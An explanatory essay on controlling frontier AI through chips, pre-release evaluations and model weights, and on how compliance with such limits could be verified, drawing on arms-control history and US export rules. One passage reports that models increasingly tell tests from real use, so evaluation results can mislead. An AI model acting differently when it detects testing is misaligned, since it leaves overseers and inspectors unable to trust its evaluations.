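# Controlling frontier AI through compute, evaluation and model weights, and whether compliance can be verified

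## Why control is sought at a few points

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known ones come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on a computer, but the same general ability could help someone design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Governments would find such harms hard to limit because a model is software with many uses, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Most proposals therefore focus on points in its production where control is easier. Three come up repeatedly: the chips that train and run the model, the tests it must pass before release, and the files that store the finished model.

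### From chip factory to user

The chain begins with ASML, a company in the Netherlands and the only one that builds the machines that print the finest circuits on AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to designs by the American company Nvidia. It then joins each processor to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Buyers install thousands of the finished chips in data centres and connect them so closely that they can work on a single problem. Compute is the usual word for the resulting processing power and for the chips that supply it.

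Training uses compute to produce a model. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and runs large amounts of data through it, much of it text. The network predicts what comes next in each passage, and an algorithm works out how each number contributed to the error and adjusts it to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, these numbers, called the model's weights, encode what the network has learned. Anyone with the files that store the weights and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

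The long initial training run on general data is called pretraining. In the shorter rounds that follow, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason through problems. At some point before release, the model goes through evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a program or whether it gives dangerous help to a user who disguises the request. On release, the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its own or a partner's servers, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each use of either kind of model is called an inference, in which a computer runs the weights on new input and produces an output.

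A training run needs thousands of chips at once. Running one copy of the trained model takes perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the case for controlling AI through its hardware. Across millions of users, though, running models (inference) takes more computing power than training them, and Amazon's cloud division once put inference at 90% of its workload. A government that controls chips therefore has strong control over training and mass-market services, but only weak control over a small group running a single copy.

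Real development is less orderly than this sequence. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, so any license or test applies to a model that soon changes. Developers also use models internally before releasing them.

The law deals with most products by punishing harmful use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to be part of any regime for AI, but think them insufficient alone, for two reasons. First, copies of a model run on so little hardware that no regulator could find every one. Second, some harms are out of all proportion to the scale of use. A model that designs a pathogen needs to do so only once, because the design can then spread without it. This is why control is sought earlier, while there are still few places to look.

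### What makes a point a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point that an activity must pass through and that few enough actors control for them to deny or condition passage. Both conditions matter, but writers on the subject often treat them loosely. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* says the term has no clear definition, and cites two Stanford engineers who use it interchangeably with "leading position". The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* lists drought alongside Taiwanese chip production and the dollar. A drought can hold up shipping, but no actor can use it to choose who gets through.

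A bottleneck, such as a drought, slows an activity without giving anyone control over who proceeds. Electricity is the clearest bottleneck for AI. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and some 2,600 gigawatts of capacity are waiting in the queue, according to figures collected in Akimitsu's (2026) survey of the industry's supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*. Akimitsu declines to give electricity a concentration score, calling it a physical and administrative constraint. It delays everyone who wants to build in America but doesn't let anyone decide who may train a model.

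A threshold is a point on a scale that determines who a rule covers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Crossing a threshold gives the developer duties but does not stop the training run, so someone else has to notice and enforce those duties. A threshold that at first covers only frontier models also covers ordinary ones a few years later, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends raising the threshold over time.

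A chokepoint mostly gives whoever controls it the power to refuse supply, as a simple calculation in Akimitsu's paper shows. When the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. If its share were a thousandth, doubling the gallium price would add 0.1% to the cost of the chip. But a factory that needs gallium and cannot get it can make nothing, whatever the price. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

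*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of how states come to hold such positions. Farrell and Newman observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs for ordinary commercial reasons. Banks, for example, wanted one reliable way to send payment instructions, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using SWIFT, a messaging cooperative based near Brussels. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or limit and penalise others' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions.

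Their two cases show that a state can have one of these abilities without the other. The United States and its European allies had both over SWIFT, as long as they agreed. Over the internet, the United States could require American companies to hand over information without asking any ally, but it had no domestic institutions that could order them to cut off another country.

Both conditions matter for AI. The hubs of chipmaking lie in several countries, so no government controls them all, and a government that can monitor activity through a hub cannot necessarily stop it. Verification also differs from the panopticon effect in a way that Farrell and Newman had no reason to dwell on. The panopticon effect informs the state that controls the hub, whereas verification must give a sceptical outsider who does not control it good evidence that a rule is being obeyed. A hub can therefore give its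 own state excellent information and still be useless for verification.

Hubs also don't last for ever. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by working on wireless.

### Four properties of compute, and what else has them

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that compute matters to what a model can do and, separately, that governments could control compute.

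The evidence that compute matters is largely historical. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than hundredfold improvement over the same period. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from buying more chips. Developers paid for them because the returns were regular. A model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor reduces error by a fixed proportion. These "scaling laws" predict average error well but particular abilities badly, which limits their use for anticipating dangerous abilities.

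The claim that control is feasible rests on four properties. Compute is *detectable*, because large training runs need large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and such a site needs permits and a power supply. But an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images of a data centre do not show what its computers are doing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer algorithms could let developers train at frontier scale on hardware scattered across separate sites and arranged to escape registration.

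Compute is also *excludable*. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time, and whoever has the chip can stop others from using it, if only by unplugging it.

Compute is *quantifiable* because chips can be counted and their speed is known. The 2023 order required owners to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could reach the order's threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. It would take somewhat longer at the speeds chips achieve in practice. This calculation puts an upper limit on what a cluster could have done but doesn't show what it actually did.

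Last, compute comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, and control gets easier the further one moves from the user towards the factory. The market shares in Sastry and colleagues' paper date from 2020 to 2023, but Akimitsu's figures for July 2026 show much the same pattern. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for extreme-ultraviolet machines, all made by ASML, scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 (TSMC has 90%), and the fast memory used in AI chips, all supplied by three firms, scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410. The use of frontier models, measured on one platform that routes requests to many of them, scores about 1,150, equivalent to eight or nine firms of equal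 size.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

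These are judgements rather than measurements, though most have solid reasons behind them. Data can be copied at almost no cost, and its volume is much easier to measure than its contents are to establish. Algorithms are ideas, which spread once published. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Leading developers have since become more secretive about their methods, which may make algorithms a little more excludable, but engineers can carry those methods in their heads, so secrecy is a weak basis for control.

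Researchers are easy to identify, but what they can contribute is hard to measure, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may direct them. Excluding foreign researchers also hurts the country that does it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the research group MacroPolo in which over two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers had trained in other countries.

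Electricity, which the comparison leaves out, would be a better point of control than any of these. Large loads are conspicuous, meters record them, and a utility can refuse a connection. But electricity fails on supply, because it comes from many producers and fuels, and a developer refused in one place can look elsewhere. A heavy load is also weak evidence of AI, since other industries and other kinds of computing use power too.

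### Chips, weights and tests differ in kind

Weights are one of the three proposed points of control, but the column for trained models shows low scores on two of the four properties. Few organisations can produce weights, but they are hard to find and hard to measure. Chips are scarce because they are difficult to make, whereas weights are scarce only while someone keeps them secret, since a copy works as well as the original. If a controlled chip goes missing, its new owner gains one chip's worth of computing, and a rival would have to obtain thousands this way to build a frontier cluster. If the weights are stolen, the thief has the whole model, and the developer cannot take it back.

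While the weights stay on the developer's servers, control over them can be very tight but imprecise. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, the first American export control on a model rather than on chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government reversed the order by the start of July.

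A developer can build and run a model without evaluating it, so a law or an agreement has to require evaluation. Graylin and Rosenwasser's comparison of three jurisdictions in mid-2026 shows how much the requirements differed. China required a security assessment and a filing before any public release, and more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The European Union required risk assessment and adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, with enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026. The US federal review, created by an executive order on 2 June, was voluntary.

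An evaluation therefore needs some other means of enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests one way, supplying the newest chips only to developers who accept oversight. Evaluation in turn provides evidence about whether a given model is dangerous, which controls on compute and model weights do not.

### The argument in five premises

The case for control at any of these points can be written out as follows.

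1. Dangerous capability depends on the point, so that nobody acquires it without passing through.
2. Few actors hold the point.
3. Those actors can deny passage or attach conditions to it.
4. Outsiders can verify that they do.
5. Whatever goes around the point is too weak, or comes too late, to defeat the purpose.

A chokepoint is something that others depend on, that few parties hold, and that those parties can refuse to supply. Before it can support a policy, compliance must also be verifiable and the alternatives must be weak. These two conditions matter most for an agreement between rivals. A government acting alone to control its own companies can rely on its own inspectors, but two governments that distrust each other can't rely on the word of each other's inspectors.

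In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) accept that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research but object to treating it as a measure of danger. *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists three criteria for any target, which should be measurable, controllable and *meaningful*. The dispute is about the third, which Sastry and colleagues' four properties do not cover. Gupta and Reddie's examples are military. Ukrainian forces use models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on boards about fourteen times less powerful than one of Nvidia's H200 chips. This is good evidence that compute does not track military harm in general. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that broad new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest general-purpose models. The case for frontier controls requires only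 this narrower claim.

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how broadly "frontier" is defined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* refers to a few companies able to carry out a frontier training run once or twice a year. Akimitsu, using a much wider sample, counts 164 frontier models in 2025 alone, 79 of them from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Under the wider definition, frontier development is not confined to a small group of firms, but the Chinese and American governments together have jurisdiction over nearly all of it, and neither can control it alone.

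A country can also hold a chokepoint without being free to decide how to use it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which is as pure a chokepoint as the industry has, yet the limits on selling ASML's older immersion machines to China came out of Dutch negotiations with the United States from 2022 to 2024. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a case study of those talks, starts from the observation that nobody had tested whether a middle-sized power can turn such a position into leverage.

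Verification is the least developed of the five, and its difficulty varies from point to point. Evaluations may be getting harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an honest developer's results can mislead both the developer and the inspector.

There are also ways around these controls. The same report found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, although larger initial training runs still help. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this shift threatens rules that use the scale of pretraining as the basis for monitoring and exclusion. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes further by modeling diminishing returns to scale, which shrink the advantage of very large systems over modest ones.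 Restrictions on total compute may then not keep frontier capability scarce.

How damaging this is depends on the purpose of the control. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while computing also gets cheaper, so that an expensive capability costs about a tenth as much a year later. At that rate, a control meant to keep a capability out of everyone's hands for good would fail, but a year's delay might be worth a great deal if the aim is to give defenders time to patch software or regulators time to see what is coming.

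## What it takes to verify a control

A government that limits the training of AI models has to find out whether developers comply. If it agreed the limit with a rival, it also has to convince the rival that they do. Suppose nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without approval. Monitoring can include estimating a data centre's size from satellite images of its cooling equipment. The estimate is useful but can't establish whether anyone broke the rule, because it doesn't show what the chips are doing. Verification requires more, such as an inspector matching the site's chips and records against the runs its owner has declared, well enough to satisfy a government that expects cheating. Enforcement could mean cutting off chip supplies to a developer that went over the limit.

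Nuclear arms control also separates verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two separate, though it notes that some equipment would do both. For example, a chip that blocks unapproved work verifies compliance by enforcing the rule.

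The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists catching cheats, deterring them, and letting compliant states show that they comply among the purposes of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains the value of verification with the prisoner's dilemma. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each fears being the only one to hold back. Restraint can last if they deal with each other repeatedly and each can quickly see when the other defects, because the threat of retaliation is then credible. The speed of detection therefore matters as well as its probability.

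### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues call the party under inspection the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The prover declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has run on them. A large cluster has thousands of high-end chips, and a large-scale use keeps that many busy for months. The verifier then has four subgoals.

| What the verifier must establish | How a prover could cheat | Who might know |
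|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Submit a tamer model and pretend that the big training run produced it | Researchers on the run |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks a required approval | Researchers, managers |
| Declared clusters did no undeclared work | Train a second model on the same chips | Staff who run the cluster |
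| No undeclared clusters exist | Put chips underground or inside another kind of plant | Builders, chip and power suppliers |

If all four claims are true, it follows logically that no large-scale use broke the rule. The scheme also shows where a proposed regime is weak. A cheat needs only one way round, and a sensible one picks the way with the lowest risk, so the chance of detection for the whole regime is roughly that of its least reliable check. Three checks that each catch 90% of violations are worth little beside a fourth that catches 10%. (A prover could also spread small violations over several checks, which Baker and colleagues would counter by setting the thresholds with a margin.)

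Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that they gave more attention to checking that monitored sites comply than to finding hidden ones, although they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models need less compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a typical example, proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre so that the owner can later show that declared work accounts for it. It leaves undeclared clusters out of scope, which is reasonable for one engineering paper but a problem when most of the field does the same.

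### Proving that something does not exist

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that no team in its territory is building one is much harder, because however open the state is about known sites, an unknown one could still exist. Harack and colleagues describe some partial remedies. Verifiers can look for inconsistencies in a state's declarations. They can also track the supply of chips. Because that supply is finite, the more chips they account for, the fewer remain for secret use, provided that nobody is making chips in secret.

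The world's frontier AI chips are not yet fully accounted for, and less is known about their locations than their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a government with legal powers would do better.

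One round of random inspections can miss a small number of violators, but repeated rounds make finding at least one more likely. Suppose a state declares 200 data centres, four of them break a rule, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance of missing all four violators is (180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197), or about 65%, so one round has about a 35% chance of finding a violation. If inspectors draw a fresh sample each time, the chance of finding at least one violation in four rounds is 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 82%. To reach 95% in a single round, they would have to visit 105 sites.

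These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they encounter. If they recognise only half, the 35% falls to about 19% and the 82% to about 56%. Inspectors also choose sites only from the list, so they will never find a violation at an unlisted site, however many rounds they carry out, and a state that understands this will move its violation to one.

Whether 82% is enough is a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, told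 Congress in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", even while defending a treaty he thought verifiable.

### Openness against secrecy

Inspection requires the prover to reveal information, which may help an enemy. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have to look inside civilian biotechnology companies and might learn trade secrets.

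To confirm that an AI training run stayed under a limit, a verifier might want an inventory of the cluster's chips, the layout of its network and details of the work itself. Daley points out that a rival could use this information to learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing and which sites serve its military. Even a series of reports stating only whether a laboratory complied could reveal how often it runs experiments.

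Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This leaves doubt, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and wider access revives the fear of spying. Better analytical software helps spies as well as inspectors, so improved monitoring can make agreement less likely. The argument concerns a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China, and it doesn't show that the cycle has to end in failure. But the debate over a nuclear test ban provides a real example. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban made the most generous assumptions about how easily a state could cheat this way, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

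The main technical hope is to produce a test result without either side revealing its secrets. In confidential computing, both sides approve a program in advance. The prover supplies its encrypted model, the verifier supplies its encrypted test questions, and the hardware releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the method would be secure against every state.

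If designers publish their inspection methods, outsiders can find the flaws and both sides can come to trust the methods, but a cheat can also study them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others confidential, so that a prover never knows everything it has to evade.

### Who might be cheating

Verifiers will often have to leave equipment such as cameras or meters on the prover's premises. Tamper-evident equipment shows traces of interference, but somebody has to visit to look for them, as IAEA inspectors do with their cameras, so a prover could cheat for some time before anyone notices. Tamper-proof equipment, which prevents interference or stops working when someone attempts it, would remove this delay but is much harder to build.

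How good the equipment must be depends on the adversary. A company answers to its own government, which can demand documents and can usually trust the chipmaker or cloud provider to report honestly. A criminal group declares nothing, so checks on declared sites miss it, but it cannot order a chip factory to build in a backdoor, as a hostile state might be able to. Baker and colleagues assume that a chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be colluding on a government's orders. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally plan for, so a product that protects a bank's data is not necessarily adequate for verification.

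Harack and colleagues assume an adversary that will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it. Few methods meet this standard. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is ready for use now, but it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. The same survey describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level adds destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception, and the scale's designers consider it not yet feasible. For hardware checks between rival states, the UN board found that expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

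### Which technologies states have managed to limit

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the success or failure of arms control depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access if the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated information if the technology is widespread. Either problem is manageable alone, but together they produce what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where any inspection close enough to detect violations would reveal too much for the inspected state to accept.

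| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Secrecy is the obstacle, and states work around it (warships, aircraft) |
| They look alike | Detection is the obstacle, and intrusive inspection can overcome it (nuclear technology) | Agreements rarely form or can't be checked (drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

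Long-range rockets are the most telling case because military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to limit as they grew more versatile and more widely used, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

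Vaynman and Volpe's data cover 24 technologies in 29 episodes, with only two in the easiest category and five in the dead zone. Because these numbers are small and Vaynman and Volpe did the classification themselves, the pattern is suggestive at best. They still expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. But their data exclude components and means of production, with microprocessors given as an example, so the history they collected has little direct bearing on an agreement about chips.

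Their reasoning can still be applied to each of the three controls. Chips are the easiest to verify, at least when it comes to counting them. A cluster of thousands is a conspicuous industrial plant, so counting chips resembles counting warships. Secrecy is a problem there too, but states have found ways to limit what inspectors see. Verifying what the chips compute is harder because one cluster can serve a search engine and an intelligence agency on the same day. Checking use therefore falls squarely in the dead zone, unless something like confidential computing can change that.

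Tests of a model cannot be observed from outside. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both for repairing it and for attacking it, so a full set of test results would show a rival how useful the model would be as a weapon. But a test can be narrow, and if the verifier learns only whether the model passed or failed, it hardly matters how many other uses the model has.

Controls on model weights are the hardest to verify. The same file can serve a bank and an army, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. Weights are data, and Harack and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to show credibly that data has not been copied.

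Harack and colleagues reply that Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism doesn't account for privacy-preserving technology. Such technology would address the secrecy half of the problem by making inspections less revealing, but it would not help find undeclared clusters.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors handle the same two tasks for nuclear material. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare how much material they have and where. IAEA inspectors measure it, check that buildings match their plans and review camera footage. To find undeclared sites, they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own more limited information.

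Nuclear inspections have had sharply different results in monitoring declared facilities and finding secret ones. The original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the system, partly through Additional Protocols that make it politically easier to inspect a suspicious site. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the system, but there were few known attempts at serious violation, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

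Much of this carries over to chips, which are also physical, useful to civilians and made by few producers. Some objections to inspection also look weaker given nuclear history. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspection or less. This optimism depends on cheap, secure ways of checking chips without exposing secrets, and on a modest first system that governments can expand later.

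The comparison with nuclear arms control fails because inspectors can't measure AI in the same way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no accepted equivalent for detecting potential harm in advance. Nuclear inspectors can swab a wall and find traces of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but a computation leaves no comparable trace. A bomb also requires a minimum amount of material, set by physics, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a stockpile of chips too small to worry about this year may be large enough to matter in two years.

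Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to accept inspection. Scientists also had time to work on nuclear verification. An international group spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

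### Relying on people

Until the hardware is ready, verifiers can make use of reports from staff, because frontier AI takes many people to develop. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If each of the 287 had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With a team of ten, the chance would be about 10%. Real employees are not independent, since they share managers, loyalties and fears, but a violator would still have reason to keep its team small.

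Whistleblower programmes have a strong domestic precedent. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to people who had reported violations, paying them 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. Reporting on one's own government is much more dangerous. A state may watch its engineers and tamper with their computers, so encrypted email does not protect them. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover send relevant staff on regular visits to a building the verifier controls, with every visit the same length so that nobody stands out. There, an employee could read the declarations about their own work and say whether they are true. Even people who don't know they are part of a violation would recognise a false description of their job.

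Interviews can uncover what people intend to hide, because several colleagues who have agreed on a lie must keep it consistent under questioning. A small, well-rehearsed group may manage this. Reliable lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could easily abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can work without the prover's consent, and they have the best record of finding hidden sites, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a government that reveals what it knows may expose its sources, so it can be certain of a breach yet unable to prove it to anyone else. Harack and colleagues add that one side's good intelligence does not reassure the other side, and they do not expect intelligence to show reliably what a data centre is computing.

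All three methods become less effective when fewer people are involved. A violator can limit the work to a few vetted loyalists, and AI systems now do much of the programming that used to require a large team. But people still have to build and run the data centre, so human sources are more promising for finding hidden clusters than for checking what a known cluster is used for.

### A rule kept and a purpose missed

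A state could pass every check described so far and still produce the danger the rule was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues say that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain mark on a test, does not establish whether the limit makes anyone safer. Their scheme also covers only large-scale use, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

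Limits on training compute are especially vulnerable to the workarounds already described, more efficient algorithms and longer computation when a model is used. Daley therefore sees training compute as a warning sign that governments can feasibly monitor for now, and would revise what they monitor as the technology changes.

Baker and colleagues would use verification to gain time for defences, not to keep a capability out of reach permanently. Speed is therefore essential, because proof of a breach is of little use as a warning once the developer has trained and copied the model. A frontier training run takes months, but inspectors who make one round a year would need four years to reach the 82% in the example above.

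## Controlling who holds advanced chips, and where

The United States has been trying to control AI through chips for longer than any other country. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the requirement to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The aim is to hold back a rival, which is different from verifying a limit that both sides have accepted. But both tasks require a government to know who has the chips and where they are, and the US record is the best evidence of how well a government can find out.

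### Which suppliers can refuse

The table below shows how much of a chokepoint each link in the supply chain is, and which governments could order its suppliers to refuse a buyer. The percentage shares come from Akimitsu and are for July 2026.

| Link | Who holds it | Who can order a refusal | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands, United States | Blocks new factories for the most advanced chips, but existing ones keep running |
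| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Taiwan, United States | Leaves a designer with processors it cannot join to fast memory |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States | Limits how many AI chips a rival can finish |
| Chip design | Nvidia, ahead of AMD and others | United States | Sends the buyer to slower chips, often Chinese ones |
| Cloud computing | Many firms, none dominant | Each host country | Sends the customer to another provider |

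The foreign direct product rule gives the US government authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology, so the rule extends American law to Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies.

How soon a refusal to supply takes effect depends on the supplier's place in the chip supply chain. Withholding a lithography machine limits what a chip factory can make several years later, and withholding chips limits the next data centre. Only a cloud provider can cut off computing that is already running, but cloud customers can switch suppliers more easily than buyers of chips or lithography machines.

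TSMC's dealings with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, show how much a single leak from a major supplier can weaken chip controls. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relied on a stockpile of TSMC processors through 2024 and 2025, and its output would have been much lower without them. US rules now presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre if the US government has not approved its designer. The manufacturer must rebut that presumption or get a licence, and the November 2026 rule leaves it fewer ways to do so.

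### From the 2022 controls to the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first restrictions on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later. The restrictions set performance limits, and Nvidia designed slower chips for China to stay within those limits. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly these slower models, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

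In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. By 2026 the US government was allowing some sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The conditions, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States and require an outside laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves.

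All these rules dealt with moving chips across borders. Renting their use was another matter. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

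The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

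"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Working on 16-bit numbers, a cluster of that size performs 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at full speed, so it would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers even clusters much too small to train a frontier model, though large enough to run one for many users. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster into linked sites.

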